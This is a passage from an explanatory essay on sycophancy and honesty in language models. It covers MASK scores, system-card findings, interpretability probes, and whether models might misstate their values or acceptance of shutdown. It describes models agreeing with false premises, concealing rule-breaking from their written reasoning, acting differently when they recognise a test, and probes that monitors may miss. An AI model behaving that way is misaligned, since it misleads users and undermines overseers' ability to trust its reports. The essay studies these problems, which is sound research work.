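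Recent scores are much higher. On a private set of 500 scenarios, Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 72.3%, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning 95.3%, and the top model 96.3%. But the score is the share of replies that aren't lies, so it includes cases where the model evades the question or has no stable belief. According to Scale Labs, such cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If they made up 30% for the top model, it would have stated its belief in about 66% of scenarios.

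*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists a MASK score of 95.4% and an honesty score of 80.0% on questions that contain a false premise, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The false-premise questions are closer to the helium case because the falsehood comes from the user. The gap between the two scores suggests that a model can do very well on MASK and still go along with false premises fairly often, although some of those failures may be due to ignorance.

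### Internal evidence from frontier models

Most of the internal experiments on sycophancy use short trivia or multiple-choice questions with known answers. They also use open-weight models, because researchers need access to the activations, and the largest of these has 72 billion parameters. The same heads and directions may not matter in a much larger model, or when a user spends an hour defending a business plan. Outside researchers studying closed frontier models usually depend on what the developers choose to publish.

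Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. Anthropic also inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and ran tests of deception and sycophancy. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the overall finding that inhibiting these representations modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. He agrees with Anthropic that the model's awareness of being tested doesn't yet distort the results much.

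A model's awareness that it is being tested could still affect how much a user should trust its "yes". Suppose a model agrees with 3.5% of false claims when it recognises a test and 39% when it doesn't. A user who relied on the test result would think a claim the model agreed with was 96% likely to be true, when the real figure was 71%.

There is also evidence that a frontier model's text can hide what its activations show. *Section 4a*, a summary of an alignment assessment from the same site as *Honesty & Hallucinations*, reports that interpretability methods regularly found representations of rule violation, concealment and manipulation while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. This resembles the claim that a model registers an error and agrees anyway, but the finding concerns rule-breaking, not agreement with a user's false belief. A feature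 that researchers label "concealment" may also respond to situations where concealment is relevant and play no part in producing the action.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored better than its recent predecessors on many of the company's alignment evaluations, yet testers found a surprising number of cases in which it confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. MASK could easily miss this, because if the model makes the same guess every time, its statement matches its "belief" and the reply counts as honest, however weak the grounds for the guess.

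### A hopeful and a worried reading

Pandey calls sycophancy "a routing failure rather than a knowledge gap". If this hopeful reading is right, the model has the knowledge it needs, and developers can repair the fault or monitor the internal error signal. Some evidence supports this reading. Chen and colleagues restored many correct answers by removing opinion heads, and training can greatly reduce sycophancy.

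Monitoring looks harder. Pandey estimates that a usable monitor would need an AUROC of roughly 0.9 with few false alarms, but his best probes reached 0.85 when he transferred them from sycophancy to false statements. He therefore presents the signal as a research tool. Suppose a probe's scores for honest and sycophantic replies follow two bell curves of equal width. If the cutoff flags 1% of honest replies, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 20% of sycophantic ones, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about half. Among 1,000 agreeing replies, of which 35 are sycophantic, the first probe would flag about seven sycophantic replies and ten honest ones.

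The same experiments also give reason to worry. If a model can write an agreeable reply while its activations mark the claim as false, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it represents. Ying and colleagues found that general truth probes, an obvious way to check, barely detect sycophantic answers. A probe trained on sycophancy does much better, but researchers can train one only after they know about the problem and have collected examples. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even detectors trained on many kinds. Pandey also notes a security risk, since anyone with access to a model's weights could disable the heads that help it object to false claims.

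Ying's steering results also weaken the hope of correcting answers by pushing activations toward truth. The directions that helped had their largest effect on questions where Llama-3.1-8B was already confident of the correct answer, and hardly any where it favoured the wrong one. A sycophantic model favours the wrong answer, so it needs help in the second kind of case. (These were plain questions without a user's opinion, so the effect might differ under pressure.)

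Both readings tend to assume that something in the model contradicts its reply at the moment it agrees. If retrieval is biased, there may be no such contradiction, and a monitor for hidden disagreement might have nothing to detect. A repair that acts before retrieval could still work, so the evidence supports the hopeful reading better on repair than on monitoring.

### From factual agreement to values and intentions

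If a model can tell a user that hydrogen is correct while internally representing helium as correct, some people may infer that it might also tell its developers that it shares their values while representing different ones. They may infer the same about its intentions, such as whether it would accept being switched off.

The analogy gives a reason not to take such statements at face value, but it isn't evidence of hidden values. Suppose a model would output "yes, I share your values" 95% of the time whether or not it shared them. By the formula for agreement, that answer makes it neither more nor less likely that the model shares your values. The model may also have no settled values for the answer to contradict.

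The mechanism may also not carry over to what a model says about its own aims. In the models Pandey tested, even agreement on matters of taste was represented along a different direction from factual correctness, and questions of taste still differ from questions about a model's aims.

Values are also harder to test than facts. With facts, researchers can select questions the model reliably answers correctly and train a probe on the known answers. They have no known answer for whether a model would accept being switched off. Asking it in a neutral prompt doesn't solve this, because the model is still replying to someone and could be saying what that person wants to hear.

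Researchers can instead compare what a model says with what it does. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes, and inferred from the choices how strongly each model preferred honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.52 in the weaker of two versions of the analysis. Expressed preferences therefore partly predict conduct across models, but leave much of the variation unexplained. MASK also measures conduct only in text, where nothing happens to the company or its customers after the model writes the press statement.
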